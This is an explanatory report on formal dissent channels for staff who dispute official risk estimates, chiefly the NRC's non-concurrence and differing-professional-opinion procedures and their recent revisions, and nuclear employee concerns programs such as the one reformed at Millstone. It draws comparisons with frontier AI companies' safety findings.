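# Formal dissent channels for staff who disagree with official risk estimates

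## What a formal dissent channel is and what it is meant to correct

A formal dissent channel is a written procedure that lets an organisation's own staff challenge one of its official judgments. Suppose an engineer at a nuclear regulator thinks a model of reactor accidents leaves out one way the plant could fail. Her agency has already signed off on the estimate based on that model, and her supervisor has heard her out and disagrees. A dissent channel gives her somewhere to send her argument, even though nobody has broken a rule.

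The agency's signed figure is an official risk estimate, meaning a judgment of how likely and how bad a harm is, numerical or not, that an organisation adopts and acts on. The engineer holds a minority technical judgment, meaning a qualified staff member's reasoned view that the official estimate, or the analysis behind it, is wrong. A full dissent channel records that judgment, requires someone to review and answer it, and lets the staff member take it to a higher level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the country's civil reactors, runs two of the best-documented channels. Staff use non-concurrence to object to a draft, and a differing professional opinion (DPO) to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. The engineer would file a DPO, because the NRC's directive on the DPO program (2023) treats a position as established once it is in a signed and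 dated official record.

Agencies have tended to create these channels after something went badly wrong. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reviewed the channels of six federal agencies in 2020. According to its report, *Stifling Dissent*, the State Department set up the first in 1971, after the Secretary of State found that he was not getting accurate information about the Vietnam War. The NRC followed in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident, and NASA added procedures after losing the shuttles Challenger and Columbia. The channels are meant to correct much the same fault in each case, which is that layers of management filter out what someone below them knows.

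POGO also distinguishes between reporting and resolution mechanisms, a difference that matters a good deal for risk estimates. A reporting mechanism, such as the State Department's, ensures that leaders see the dissent. They normally reply within 60 days but are not guaranteed to engage with the argument. A resolution mechanism, such as the NRC's, investigates the disputed point and reaches a conclusion. Resolution takes longer but is much more likely to produce an identifiable change, and agencies mostly use it for technical disputes.

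### The estimates in dispute

In nuclear safety, the official estimate often comes from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that estimates the probability of an accident from the probabilities that parts or people will fail. Analysts begin with an initiating event, such as a loss of power, and draw an event tree whose branches show whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree for each system shows how it could fail. According to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, analysts estimate the frequency of every sequence that ends in damage to the reactor core and add these up to get the core damage frequency. Two further levels of analysis estimate the release of radioactivity and its effects on people and land.

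Because the total is a sum, a sequence that nobody thought of counts as zero. Suppose the listed sequences add up to 6 core-damage accidents per 100,000 years, and the one the engineer has in mind would add another 5. The limit for reactor designs is 1 in 10,000 years, or 10 in 100,000, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a set of proposals for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The official total is within that limit, but including the missing sequence raises it to 11 in 100,000, which is over. Modern assessments do include uncertainty analyses, as the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* notes, but analyzing how sure the analysts are about the listed sequences is little help with one they left out.

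Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, also make official risk estimates, and they state them largely in words. One kind is a finding that a new model falls below a danger threshold in the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that Claude Opus 5 does not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research and development (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Anthropic also placed Claude Fable 5.1 below a threshold for biological danger, but it admitted "some uncertainty" about that judgment and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model.

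The other kind of estimate is the risk report, in which a company judges how dangerous a model is. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic worked through a numbered list of pathways to harm, including sabotage of research at other AI developers and sabotage of decisions inside major governments. The list serves roughly the same purpose as the accident sequences in a PRA, and it can omit a pathway in the same way. In August 2026, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

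An outside review shows what a technical objection to such a verdict looks like. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the evaluation organisation METR, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research is very low. An employee who reached the same view would hold a minority technical judgment, even if she thought the risk might well turn out to be very low, because she would be disputing the analysis. She would also face a difficulty that the nuclear engineer mostly avoids, because a reviewer can add a missing sequence to a PRA and recompute the total, but there is no agreed way to calculate whether a risk is "low" or "very low".

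### Technical dissent, employee concerns and whistleblowing

The engineer's complaint is that an estimate is wrong, which is easy to confuse with two other things staff may want to report. A technician who finds that a valve sticks has an employee concern, meaning that something is unsafe whatever the official estimate is. An inspector who reports that a manager falsified the valve's test record is whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside an organisation, usually under legal protection. It need not involve any technical disagreement. A single dispute can involve more than one of these. If the engineer's supervisor ordered her to delete her calculation from the file, she would have misconduct to report as well as her disagreement with the estimate.

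Organisations write separate rules for these cases, and a rule written for one may not cover the others. The NRC excludes allegations of fraud, waste, abuse and misconduct from the DPO program and directs them to its Inspector General or to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblower matters. It has another program for anonymous submissions. Inspectors general, in turn, look for waste, fraud and breaches of law, and the chairman of their council said in 2018 that they "are not to settle policy disputes", as quoted by POGO. An investigator who took up the engineer's case would find that everyone had acted in good faith and would have to close the file, with the accident sequence still missing from the model.

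Legal protection has similar gaps. Federal whistleblower statutes do not always cover disagreement with policy, and the Office of Special Counsel told POGO that it was "untested" whether they would protect the use of a dissent channel. Some dissenters can use whistleblower law. For staff who suffer reprisal over a DPO, the NRC lists a complaint under the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 among the possible remedies. But many disagreements about risk do not fit the wording of the statutes well. The federal law for contractors covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger may be difficult to prove for AI, where experts disagree about the risks and it is hard to say when they would arrive. The nuclear engineer would have much the same difficulty, because she claims only that a small probability should be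 somewhat higher.

### Five questions for comparing channels

Procedures with similar names can differ greatly in what they require people to do. Five questions cover most of the differences.

1. Who may file? POGO found that the State Department's channel was open only to direct-hire employees with US citizenship, while the NRC also admits contractors. It matters too whether dissenters must give their names; at the NRC a manager can file on behalf of someone who wants confidentiality.
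2. Who reviews the dissent? It may go to the leadership's own policy staff, as at the State Department, or to specialists who had no part in the disputed position, which is the NRC's aim.
3. Who decides? The reviewers may have no power to settle the matter. An NRC panel only makes recommendations, and the decision normally falls to the head of the office that produced the disputed document, or to a deputy.
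4. What does the organisation record, and what does it publish? The State Department releases very little, and it took a lawsuit to oblige it to release dissent messages more than 25 years old. At the NRC a dissenter can ask for publication of the case file, though management has the last word.
5. Is there an appeal? NRC employees have one, to the agency's senior career official or to the commissioners themselves. Its contractors have none.

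An office head who rules on a dissent against her own office's risk estimate knows the subject better than most of her colleagues, but she also has a reason to want the estimate to stand. Independent review, a written record and an appeal each partly offset that interest, and a channel that lacks all three depends heavily on the character of one manager.

### When a channel corrects an error

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had run its differing professional opinion (DPO) procedure for almost four decades before one of its improvement specialists found that the program's documents did not define effectiveness and tried to define it. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) calls a dissent "viable" if, under the right conditions, it would substantially change a decision, a position or the basis for either. Such a dissent improves the agency's decisions only if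 its holder raises it and the process then ends in an appropriate decision. The improvement is lost if the holder keeps quiet, or if she files and the agency wrongly changes nothing.

Somebody must of course notice the error before any of this can happen. With that step added, the reasoning becomes a product of three probabilities:

P(error corrected) = P(noticed) × P(filed if noticed) × P(rightly decided if filed)

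Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff notice 80 per cent of the serious errors in official estimates, file a dissent about 30 per cent of those they notice, and the organisation decides half of those dissents correctly. The channel then corrects about one serious error in eight (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12). Doubling the filing rate to 0.6 would double that figure to 0.24. If staff instead noticed every serious error but filed at the original rate, the figure would rise only to 0.15, because they already notice most of them. On these numbers, an organisation whose staff are reluctant to file would do better to spend money on changing that than on hiring sharper analysts.

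The factors also affect one another. Harrison found from interviews that people's reluctance to file appeared to go with their sense that the process was unpleasant, and that a main source of this was the belief that it did not work. Bad decisions in this year's cases can therefore lower next year's filing rate. If the rate fell from 0.3 to 0.15, the product in the example would drop to 0.06 even if the quality of review stayed the same. Lack of awareness also lowers the filing rate, since staff who have never heard of a channel cannot use it.

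A count of cases is therefore a poor measure of how well a channel works. As Harrison observes, the number of filings can rise or fall for good reasons or bad ones. A quiet year may mean that staff are afraid, or that they settled their differences informally. The formula leaves out informal settlements. The NRC makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year, and nobody can measure how many disagreements its staff resolve in ordinary discussion. The agency also has a reason besides correction to keep its procedures. The people Harrison interviewed widely agreed that the NRC would keep them even if no dissent ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing.

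A dissent channel also has to review mistaken dissents. If one dissent in ten is right (another invented figure) and the organisation recognises half of the right ones, it conducts twenty reviews for every error it corrects. An objection to a draft can also delay the document, which may itself be a safety improvement, and reviewers will sometimes uphold a mistaken dissent and make a sound estimate worse. In Harrison's material, the people who filed dissents worried mainly about whether the procedures were effective, while the managers who decided them worried mainly about efficiency. He called reconciling the two the biggest challenge of the project.

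He recommended leaving entry as open as before and varying the depth of review. A manager could close a repeated issue without a panel if there was no new information and an earlier review had been thorough, or could appoint fewer than the usual three reviewers to a simpler case. This would certainly save hours, but it would also put more weight on the manager's first impression. Short reviews pose the greatest risk to dissents that look like old complaints but contain something new.

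## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written procedures for staff dissent

An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagrees with an official risk estimate has three written procedures available, and her choice depends mostly on how far the decision has progressed. The broadest is the Open Door Policy, which lets any employee ask to discuss any concern with any manager, including the commissioners and the Chairman, according to *Open Work Environment*, a summary of the agency's policies. The other two procedures are non-concurrence, for drafts, and the differing professional opinion (DPO), for adopted positions. Both start with a form and create a numbered file. If she objects to a draft through non-concurrence and loses, she may raise the same argument as a DPO once the document is issued.

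### Objecting to a draft

Before the NRC issues a document, the draft goes to staff who sign to confirm that the content in their own area is accurate and the approach is sound. A non-concurrence is a refusal to sign, with reasons. Under the NRC's (2020) directive on the process, the document's author, contributors and reviewers can file one, as can anyone whose signature the document needs. Other employees need a manager's permission, and contractors cannot file.

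The engineer tells her supervisor and the official who will sign the document, and normally submits the form within five business days. Her supervisor adds comments and can join the dissent. The case then goes to an approver, normally the senior executive one step above the signer, who appoints a coordinator or takes the role personally. The coordinator agrees on a summary of the issues with the engineer and writes an evaluation, which is required only if she ticked the box requesting it. The completed form goes to everyone on the signature list, and colleagues who have already signed may change their minds.

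The document normally has to wait until the approver has signed the form. This delay is the dissenter's only power over the document, because the approver can leave the text unchanged. NRC staff recently asked the commissioners to approve changes to routine reactor inspections, and recorded in their paper that they had considered a non-concurrence about how inspectors decide whether a finding is more than minor. An employee who wants neither to sign nor to argue can ask to be removed from the signature list. This requires no form or evaluation, but her supervisor must tell the signer about any disagreement behind the request.

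This review is less independent than a DPO because the approver belongs to the same line of management as the signer, and no outside specialist has to examine the argument. Its advantage is that it happens before the estimate becomes official, when nobody has to defend having adopted it. The directive sets no fixed time limit. The schedule depends on the document's due date, and the signer should extend it if a dissent needs more time.

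### A DPO under the 2023 directive

The NRC described its differing professional opinion (DPO) procedure most fully in its July 2023 directive. The agency has since shortened the procedure, but the longer version shows how much a careful review of a technical dissent can involve. An engineer first had to discuss her disagreement with her own managers, or with those responsible for the disputed position, unless special circumstances prevented it. Nobody had to track or record these discussions.

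If discussion did not resolve the disagreement, the employee filled in a form. On it, she summarised the agency's position, explained her own view and its importance for safety, assessed the consequences if the agency did not adopt it, and proposed alternatives. She rated the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity each as high, medium or low. She also listed the expertise that reviewers would need, and she could nominate panel members in order of preference. The directive entitled her to do all this during working hours, for an amount of time agreed with her supervisor.

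The manager of the Differing Views Program and the director of the Office of Enforcement then had ten business days to accept or refuse the case. They could refuse an issue that the engineer had already taken through the process, unless she had significant new information. They could seek advice on this decision from a "Tiger Team", a list of specialists from across the agency. The next step was an attempt at settlement, called rapid resolution, which had a target of another ten business days. The program manager usually arranged a meeting between the engineer and the official who would decide her case. A settlement closed the case only if she agreed to withdraw it.

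If the dispute was not settled, the agency had ten business days to appoint a panel, normally of three people, including one from the engineer's list if she had supplied a list. The chair was a senior executive or senior-level adviser, normally from an office other than the one handling the case. No panel member could have authority over the engineer, and as far as possible the agency chose people who had not helped form the disputed position. An office head who already agreed with her completely could skip the panel.

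The panel met the engineer, wrote a short summary of the issues and sent it to her for agreement. The summary helped the panel avoid answering an objection she hadn't made, and it set the limits of the review. If the missing accident sequence revealed a second fault in the model, the panel could examine that fault only if both the decision-maker and the director of Enforcement approved. Otherwise the engineer had to pursue it separately, perhaps through a new DPO.

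The panel's goal was to report within 75 business days of its appointment. It could interview staff, borrow experts from other offices and consult the national laboratories on very specialised questions. The head of the office that had produced the disputed document, or a deputy, then had 30 business days to issue a reasoned written decision. The goals for each step (10, 10, 10, 75 and 30) add up to the overall goal of 135 business days.

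An employee (but not a contractor) who was still dissatisfied had 15 business days to appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's senior career official, or to the commissioners if her office reported to them. The original decision-maker submitted a statement of views, and the appeal official could review the case however they saw fit, without a new panel. The goal was to finish an appeal within 77 business days. The whole process, including the time to file the appeal, could take 227 business days, or about 45 working weeks, and the agency could extend both goals. The NRC wrote in the directive that the program should not become a "schedule-driven process" that overlooked the significance and complexity of the issues.

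### Who decides, and who may know

The panel only advised, so an office head could overrule three specialists who had studied the engineer's argument for months, and the directive did not require her to get a second opinion first. She did have to give her reasons in enough detail for an independent reader to follow, and the panel's report went into the same file as her decision, so later readers could compare the two.

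The panel was not allowed to consider the dissenter's qualifications or possible motives. This matters in a small technical community, where colleagues may know that a dissenter has lost similar arguments before, or that she wanted the job of the person whose analysis she is attacking, even though she may still be right. The directive also required her to keep doing any work that the agency's decision required of her, even if she still thought the decision was wrong.

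An employee who feared exposure could give an unsigned differing professional opinion (DPO) to a manager or to the program manager, who would file it as her surrogate and carry messages between her and the panel. The agency did not accept an anonymous DPO, meaning one whose author nobody knew, but could refer it to investigators or to the staff who handle allegations. One practical reason for not accepting it is that a panel cannot agree a summary of issues with a person it cannot reach. The NRC acknowledged that it might not always be able to protect the identity of an employee who used a surrogate, and colleagues may recognise an argument they have heard at meetings.

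When a dissenter asked the NRC to publish the case file, with or without her name, the agency aimed to review the request within ten business days. The official who had ruled on the dissent made the final decision about which parts to release, after consulting the agency's lawyers where necessary. This meant an official could decide whether the public read a panel report that the same official had overruled. While a case was open, its documents went only to people who needed them, but the dissenter could discuss the case in detail before the agency's advisory committees, even at public meetings, if she coordinated with her managers.

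### How the rules took shape

The program's early rules were in a chapter of the agency's internal manual, which a review panel examined in 1989–90. In September 2000, the NRC's Inspector General published an audit of the program. The executive director responded by issuing interim guidance, then asked a special review panel to advise on it and on any other problems in the process. The panel read the files of cases since the previous review in 1994, looked at other federal agencies' programs and interviewed senior managers. The NRC published its report in 2002 as NUREG-1763. One stated objective of the directive (NRC 1999), as revised in May 2004, was an independent and impartial review by knowledgeable people, which the expert panel of 2023 was also meant to provide.

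The agency was still adjusting both procedures a decade later, and it described changes to non-concurrence on its public blog in June and changes to DPOs in November (NRC, 2014). The most systematic attempt to improve them was the 2018 improvement project, in which Harrison gathered more than 400 concerns and 200 suggestions from staff, managers and outsiders, including two power companies and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. He checked the concerns against the agency's tracking data, which confirmed the complaints about slowness, the fault managers cared about most. The data contained nothing that could confirm or refute the other complaints, such as those about biased review.

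Harrison also used a 2013 report by the consultancy LinkVisum to compare the NRC with NASA, the air traffic arm of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the drug evaluation centre of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the drug company Pfizer. FAA staff could object formally only to management directives, and only over serious operational or legal concerns or substantive flaws in the process. Harrison rejected that model because the NRC's senior managers largely agreed that entry to their own process should stay unrestricted. The FDA required managers who departed from a recommendation to explain why in a memo, but Harrison thought the NRC's written decisions already served that purpose.

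He did want to copy NASA, the FDA and Pfizer in having an ombudsman, a neutral official who helps settle disputes. He also recommended making the outcomes of dissents more visible, since the FDA's survey results had improved after it did so. The comparison is little help in judging which channel corrects the most errors, because NASA, the FAA and the FDA measured performance only through surveys, and the NRC also relied on them.

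The 2023 directive included several of Harrison's recommendations. Deputies could now decide cases, senior-level advisers could chair panels, and the Tiger Team was created. The directive gave the ombudsman no duties, and the program manager took on mediation. Harrison wrote that the NRC already accepted anonymous DPOs, but the 2023 directive excludes them. He may have been thinking of filing through a surrogate.

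### Filings and appeals

Staff rarely use the formal procedures. They had filed 63 DPOs since 2008, or between three and four a year, according to *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), an NRC report to Congress. Non-concurrences have been more frequent, but apparently never exceeded 25 a year from 2007 to 2019, judging by the scale of a chart on an NRC poster. By March 2026 the two procedures together produced about ten cases a year or fewer, according to *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), an article in the American Nuclear Society's magazine, Nuclear News.

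Dissenters appealed 25 of the 63 DPOs, and only one appeal changed the outcome. The NRC concluded that appeals were not worth the resources they required, and in 2025 it abolished them through an interim policy. The low success rate could mean that nearly all the first decisions were sound, but it could also mean that senior officials seldom overruled their subordinates. It also doesn't measure any effect that the possibility of appeal had on the first decision. An office head who expects her superior to read the file has a reason to answer the panel's report carefully.

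### The 2025 and 2026 revisions

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, a law meant to speed the building of new reactors. It required the NRC to assess ways of keeping a dissent's effects on decisions and schedules in proportion to its safety significance. In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to revise its rules to make nuclear deployment easier. Most of the people Harrison interviewed in 2018 had already accepted the idea of proportionality. Outside government, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) also recommended scaling the response to each dissent to its safety significance, so that differing views did not consume disproportionate resources.

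Besides shortening deadlines, the 2025 interim policy required staff to try the Open Door Policy before filing, a step that had been optional in 2023. An analysis tool would sort dissents by significance. Staff would document low-significance issues and close them without further action. They would transfer high-significance issues to other procedures, such as the one the agency uses for risk decisions about newly emerging problems. Only medium-significance issues would get further review within the program, to look for gaps in regulations or guidance and for possible rule violations.

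In March 2026 the agency put a revised program into effect, with tighter targets again.

| | Earlier rules | 2025 interim policy | March 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | No fixed limit; average of 59 business days | 20 days | 11–15 business days |
| DPO decision | Goal of 135 business days | 30 days | 11–21 business days |
| DPO appeal | Goal of 77 business days | No appeal | Not mentioned by Nuclear News |

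According to Nuclear News, under the revised procedures, staff use a safety screening tool to rank each dissent and devote more resources to more significant issues. They also check whether the agency has dealt with the issue before. Reviewers now work only on the dissent until they finish, whereas they previously reviewed it alongside their normal duties.

Some of the 2023 procedure clearly remains. Non-concurrence still covers drafts, the DPO still covers settled positions, and the agency still screens cases and checks for repeats. It is less clear whether the panel remains, because the article mentions the staff assigned to a case but not how many there are or whether the dissenter can nominate one. The old timetable cannot have remained, because the goals for the three steps before a panel started work totalled 30 business days, which is more than the new maximum for an entire DPO.

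Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the agency made the change because it had been slow and many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". Harrison's tracking data support the claim that it was slow, but King gave no figures for how many issues were minor. Faster decisions can also help the dissenter. A DPO challenges an estimate that the agency is already using, so if the engineer is right, a decision on day 21 corrects the error 114 business days sooner than one on day 135. But the agency is under orders to license reactors faster, which gives it another reason to prefer short reviews.

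The agency tested the new process on two cases before the launch. They took an average of 7.5 business days, about 87 per cent less than the old average. Both were non-concurrences, which had never needed an independent panel. The tests show that staff can finish such a case quickly when they give it their whole attention, but not how quickly they could finish a DPO on a complicated model. Nuclear News did not report what the reviewers decided or whether the dissenters thought their arguments had received a proper answer.

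### Whether four weeks is enough for a risk model

The new target of 21 business days may be realistic for a dispute that reviewers can settle by reading the file and redoing a calculation. The old timetable included waiting as well as work. If each member of a 2023 panel spent one day a week on the case, the 75 business days allowed for the report would contain 15 days of work, which a full-time reviewer could finish within 21. This only partly answers the concern that 21 days is too short to re-examine a complex probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

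Other disputes would be harder to shorten. To test the engineer's claim about a missing accident sequence, reviewers might have to build a new branch of the event tree, find failure data for equipment the model had never included, and ask a national laboratory to check the result. Assigning three people to the review full time would not make the laboratory answer sooner. Even agreeing on the summary of issues could take ten business days under the old rules, while the panel waited for the dissenter's comments.

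The 2025 policy moves the most serious of these cases elsewhere, so that the short deadline would apply to the transfer and the analysis could take longer. This seems sensible, but the NRC's report to Congress does not explain what part a dissenter plays after a transfer. Under the 2023 directive, the engineer had a nominee on the panel and a written answer to the issues she had agreed.

Sorting is a more serious difficulty because staff must judge an issue's significance before anyone has analysed it, and they can screen out a dissent by relying on the estimate it disputes. Suppose an engineer argues that the official model omits an accident sequence that would raise the total risk above the limit for reactor designs. A screener who checks the official model will find that the sequence contributes nothing to the total, so the dissent will appear to be of low significance even if the engineer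 is right.

In 2023 a low rating could affect the size of the panel or the schedule, but it did not close the case. Harrison's proposal to let managers close some dissents without a panel had kept the right of appeal for those cases. The 2025 policy allowed quick closure without an appeal. If staff wrongly rated an engineer's dissent as low, she could still use the open door policy or take her concern to Congress, but nobody at a higher level had to review the rating.

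A screener could avoid much of this trouble by rating each dissent as if the dissenter were right. A trivial issue would still be rated trivial, so the agency could close it in a few days. The missing sequence would go to people with time to model it. Neither the NRC's report nor the Nuclear News article specifies whose figures the screening tool uses.

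## Employee concerns programs at nuclear companies

An engineer at a power company who disputes a risk estimate has a harder task than one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), because her employer loses money whenever the reactor is shut. Staff at a frontier AI company face a similar conflict when they doubt a safety finding about a model the company wants to sell. Nuclear companies' employee concerns programs are therefore the closest precedent for a dissent channel at an AI company. An outside regulator that can keep a plant shut also backs these programs.

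An employee concerns program is an office inside a nuclear company or contractor where staff can raise safety concerns outside the normal line of management. It accepts many more kinds of complaint than the NRC's differing professional opinion (DPO) procedure, including complaints about faulty equipment, harassment and security lapses. It is less suited to long technical arguments because it normally relies on investigators rather than a panel of specialists.

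### How a concern moves through a program

Northeast Utilities rebuilt its employee concerns program in 1997 at Millstone, its three-reactor station in Connecticut. The program is unusually well documented because the NRC had ordered the company to fix it. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), a paper for the NRC's commissioners, describes the program's three steps.

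At intake, a trained interviewer wrote the concern down and checked the record with the employee. Staff kept the employee's identity confidential even if she had not asked them to, and they first tried to settle the matter informally. If that failed, the concern went to triage, where staff classified it and recommended a plan to the program's director. An investigator then determined whether the concern was substantiated and kept the employee informed. A case counted as "resolved" once there was an approved plan to correct the problem, but as "closed" only when the plan had been carried out.

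Cases also moved between offices. The program referred some personnel complaints to human resources under a written protocol. The NRC sometimes shares an allegation with the company and asks for a response, so the company may examine a concern that an employee deliberately took to the NRC instead.

These programs are only partly independent of line management. By 1998, Millstone's program director reported to a vice president for human services, who reported to the vice president of operations. A panel of employees partly offset this by auditing the program and reporting directly to the president of the nuclear business.

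Employees do not have to use the program. An executive of Dominion Energy, Millstone's later owner, said in The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021) that workers could also go directly to the NRC.

### What the law requires

The law protects nuclear workers who raise concerns, but no general NRC rule requires a company to have an office to receive those concerns. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 prohibits retaliation against these workers, and the NRC enforces a matching regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, against the companies it licenses. *EA-98-325* (1999), an NRC notice of violation, explains that a company may not dismiss, demote or otherwise penalise an employee for protected activities, which include reporting a safety concern to the employer. An employee who wants her job back files a complaint with the Department of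 Labor under section 211, while the NRC acts against the company.

The NRC, which calls retaliation "discrimination", looks for four things before it investigates: the employee engaged in protected activity, the employee then suffered an adverse action, the people responsible knew about the activity, and the activity was at least part of their reason for the action. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*, only 41 per cent of that year's retaliation concerns from reactor sites met this initial test.

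In practice, the nuclear rule has also covered technical disagreement. One of the Millstone supervisors in the 1999 notice had lost responsibility for a valve program after openly disagreeing with other managers. The NRC treated his objections as protected activity, although he had not accused anyone of misconduct.

In a May 1996 policy statement on raising safety concerns without fear of retaliation, the Commission said it expects companies to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to take concerns to their managers or to the NRC. It also expects companies to review concerns promptly, rank them by potential safety significance and tell employees the outcome. The policy statement is not binding, and concerns programs are an industry practice. Dominion's executive said in 2021 that every nuclear plant had one, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC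 Safety Culture* (2017) attributed them only to "some" plants.

The NRC finds out whether companies are meeting the expectations mainly through its allegations program, which receives complaints from workers and others, and through inspectors' interviews with plant staff. It considers a work environment "chilled" when a chilling effect has spread beyond an isolated case. If it concludes that an environment is chilled and that the company needs to act, it typically sends a chilling effect letter. It can also issue a binding order.

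### Millstone

In March 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, noticed that Millstone Unit 1 was moving all its hot fuel into the storage pool at every refuelling. According to TIME's *Nuclear Warriors*, federal guidelines allowed older plants like this one to move only a third of the fuel under normal conditions. The plant was also supposed to let the fuel cool for 250 hours first, but sometimes waited only 65. These shortcuts saved about two weeks per refuelling, or roughly $7 million, because replacement power cost $500,000 a day. The company's safety report was supposed to show that the plant could cope with losing its most important cooling system, but Galatis found that it covered the loss of a much less critical one.

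Galatis described the problem in a memo that June, but the company did not act on it for three months. In 1993, after he wrote to the vice president of nuclear engineering and threatened to go to the NRC, the vice president created a task force. The vice president later told TIME that Galatis's calculations were too conservative, that the pool had never boiled, and that the two sides had "legitimate professional differences of opinion". But a pool that has never boiled in normal service provides little evidence about what would happen if its main cooling system failed.

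The outside regulator, the NRC, was also slow to act. The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant* reported that Galatis petitioned the agency in August 1995, alleging that the plant had handled its fuel this way for 20 years. According to TIME, safety reports showed that NRC officials had known about the practice since at least 1987. In October the agency told him that his petition against a licence amendment was outside the scope of the relevant rules, and two weeks later it granted the amendment. Meanwhile, a company task force preparing the pool had found six serious problems, most of which Galatis had already raised.

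An NRC investigation that autumn found potential violations, and in December the agency told the company that before restarting Unit 1 it had to explain how it would comply with its licence. Equipment problems shut down the other two reactors in early 1996. In June the NRC put all three in a category of plants that needed the commissioners' permission to restart.

A separate NRC review group examined ten years of employee concerns at Millstone. It found that the agency had received an average of 42 allegations a year, a sign that the company's own program was not working. The vast majority had little safety significance, but a few turned out to matter, according to the NRC's (1996) summary. The company's own studies had identified the underlying problems as early as 1991. The group also criticised NRC staff, some of whom had seen allegations as a distraction from more important work.

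Under the NRC's order *EA-96-439*, issued on 24 October 1996, Northeast Utilities could not restart any reactor until it had produced and begun a plan for handling safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and had hired an independent overseer approved by the NRC. The overseer's team could not include anyone who had worked on the activities it would examine. The overseer had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least quarterly, and the company had to respond to each recommendation. The oversight would continue until the NRC was satisfied that the company had corrected the conditions that led to the order.

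The company set four criteria for restart. It had to show that employees were willing to raise concerns, that managers resolved them effectively, that the concerns program dealt with those managers had not settled, and that managers could identify and fix departments where people were afraid to speak. The overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, measured progress partly through structured interviews with 239 workers in 1997 and 298 in early 1998. It graded the company from red to green, and restart required at least a plain yellow.

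The program grew from three or four full-time staff to about 25. After several badly handled cases in 1997 risked frightening staff, an executive board began to review proposed disciplinary actions. The NRC checked a sample of 18 case files and found the investigations unbiased and the conclusions properly supported.

Employees also used the concerns program more. It received 96 concerns in 1996 and 199 in 1997. By April 1998 the company had substantiated 53 from the first year and 109 from the second, so by its own assessment the share that were valid stayed at about 55 per cent even as filings doubled. Allegations to the NRC hardly changed, from 71 to 74, but the agency judged that this did not in itself indicate a poor environment, because employees were taking far more concerns to the company.

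The commissioners authorised Unit 3 to restart in June 1998 and lifted the order in early 1999. To discourage flattering reports, the overseer's contract had barred it from working for the company for a year after the order ended. In *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, Travers (1999) told the commissioners that the NRC's staff did not object to dropping this restriction so that the company could keep using the consultants. The staff thought the overseer had been suitably critical, but a future overseer might be less critical if it expected the same exception.

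The people who had raised concerns gained much less from the reforms. Galatis left in 1996 with a severance agreement, according to Christianity Today. The NRC found in a 1999 notice that the company had retaliated against three supervisors. It demoted two in 1993, one partly for supporting a colleague who had raised the fuel issue. It dismissed the third in 1995, after he told senior managers and the concerns program that his boss had threatened to fire him if a safety modification was late. NRC staff at first found too little evidence in his case, and the Commission had to reopen it. The agency imposed no fine for the three violations because the company had since made broad reforms.

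The company still paid far more than it had saved. The NRC (1997) proposed $2.1 million in fines for other violations, its largest civil penalty up to then, and repairs cost at least $1 billion. Unit 1 never reopened. A later NRC survey found that nine plant sites had to change their fuel practices or the safety analyses behind their licences. It also found safety margins adequate, which partly supports the company's view of the danger, though not its view of its legal obligations.

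### Watts Bar and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, had been under an NRC order about its work environment since 2009. In January 2016, someone complained to TVA's inspector general about a chilled and hostile environment among operations staff at its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. The inspector general investigated and alerted the NRC, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017).

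That March the NRC sent TVA a chilling effect letter. The NRC (2016) found that some operations employees may not have felt free to raise safety concerns, and that people outside the control room may have unduly influenced licensed operators. It asked TVA to assess the problem in depth and to submit a plan within 30 days.

TVA already had a process, similar to Millstone's executive board, for checking that disciplinary actions were lawful and would not discourage others from speaking up. According to the NRC (2017), an inspection found that Watts Bar had failed to apply this process properly from November 2014 to August 2016. This violated the 2009 order. Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Order Outlines TVA Corrective Actions* (2017) reported that the NRC and TVA settled through mediation, and that TVA agreed to extensive corrective actions under a new order but paid no fine.

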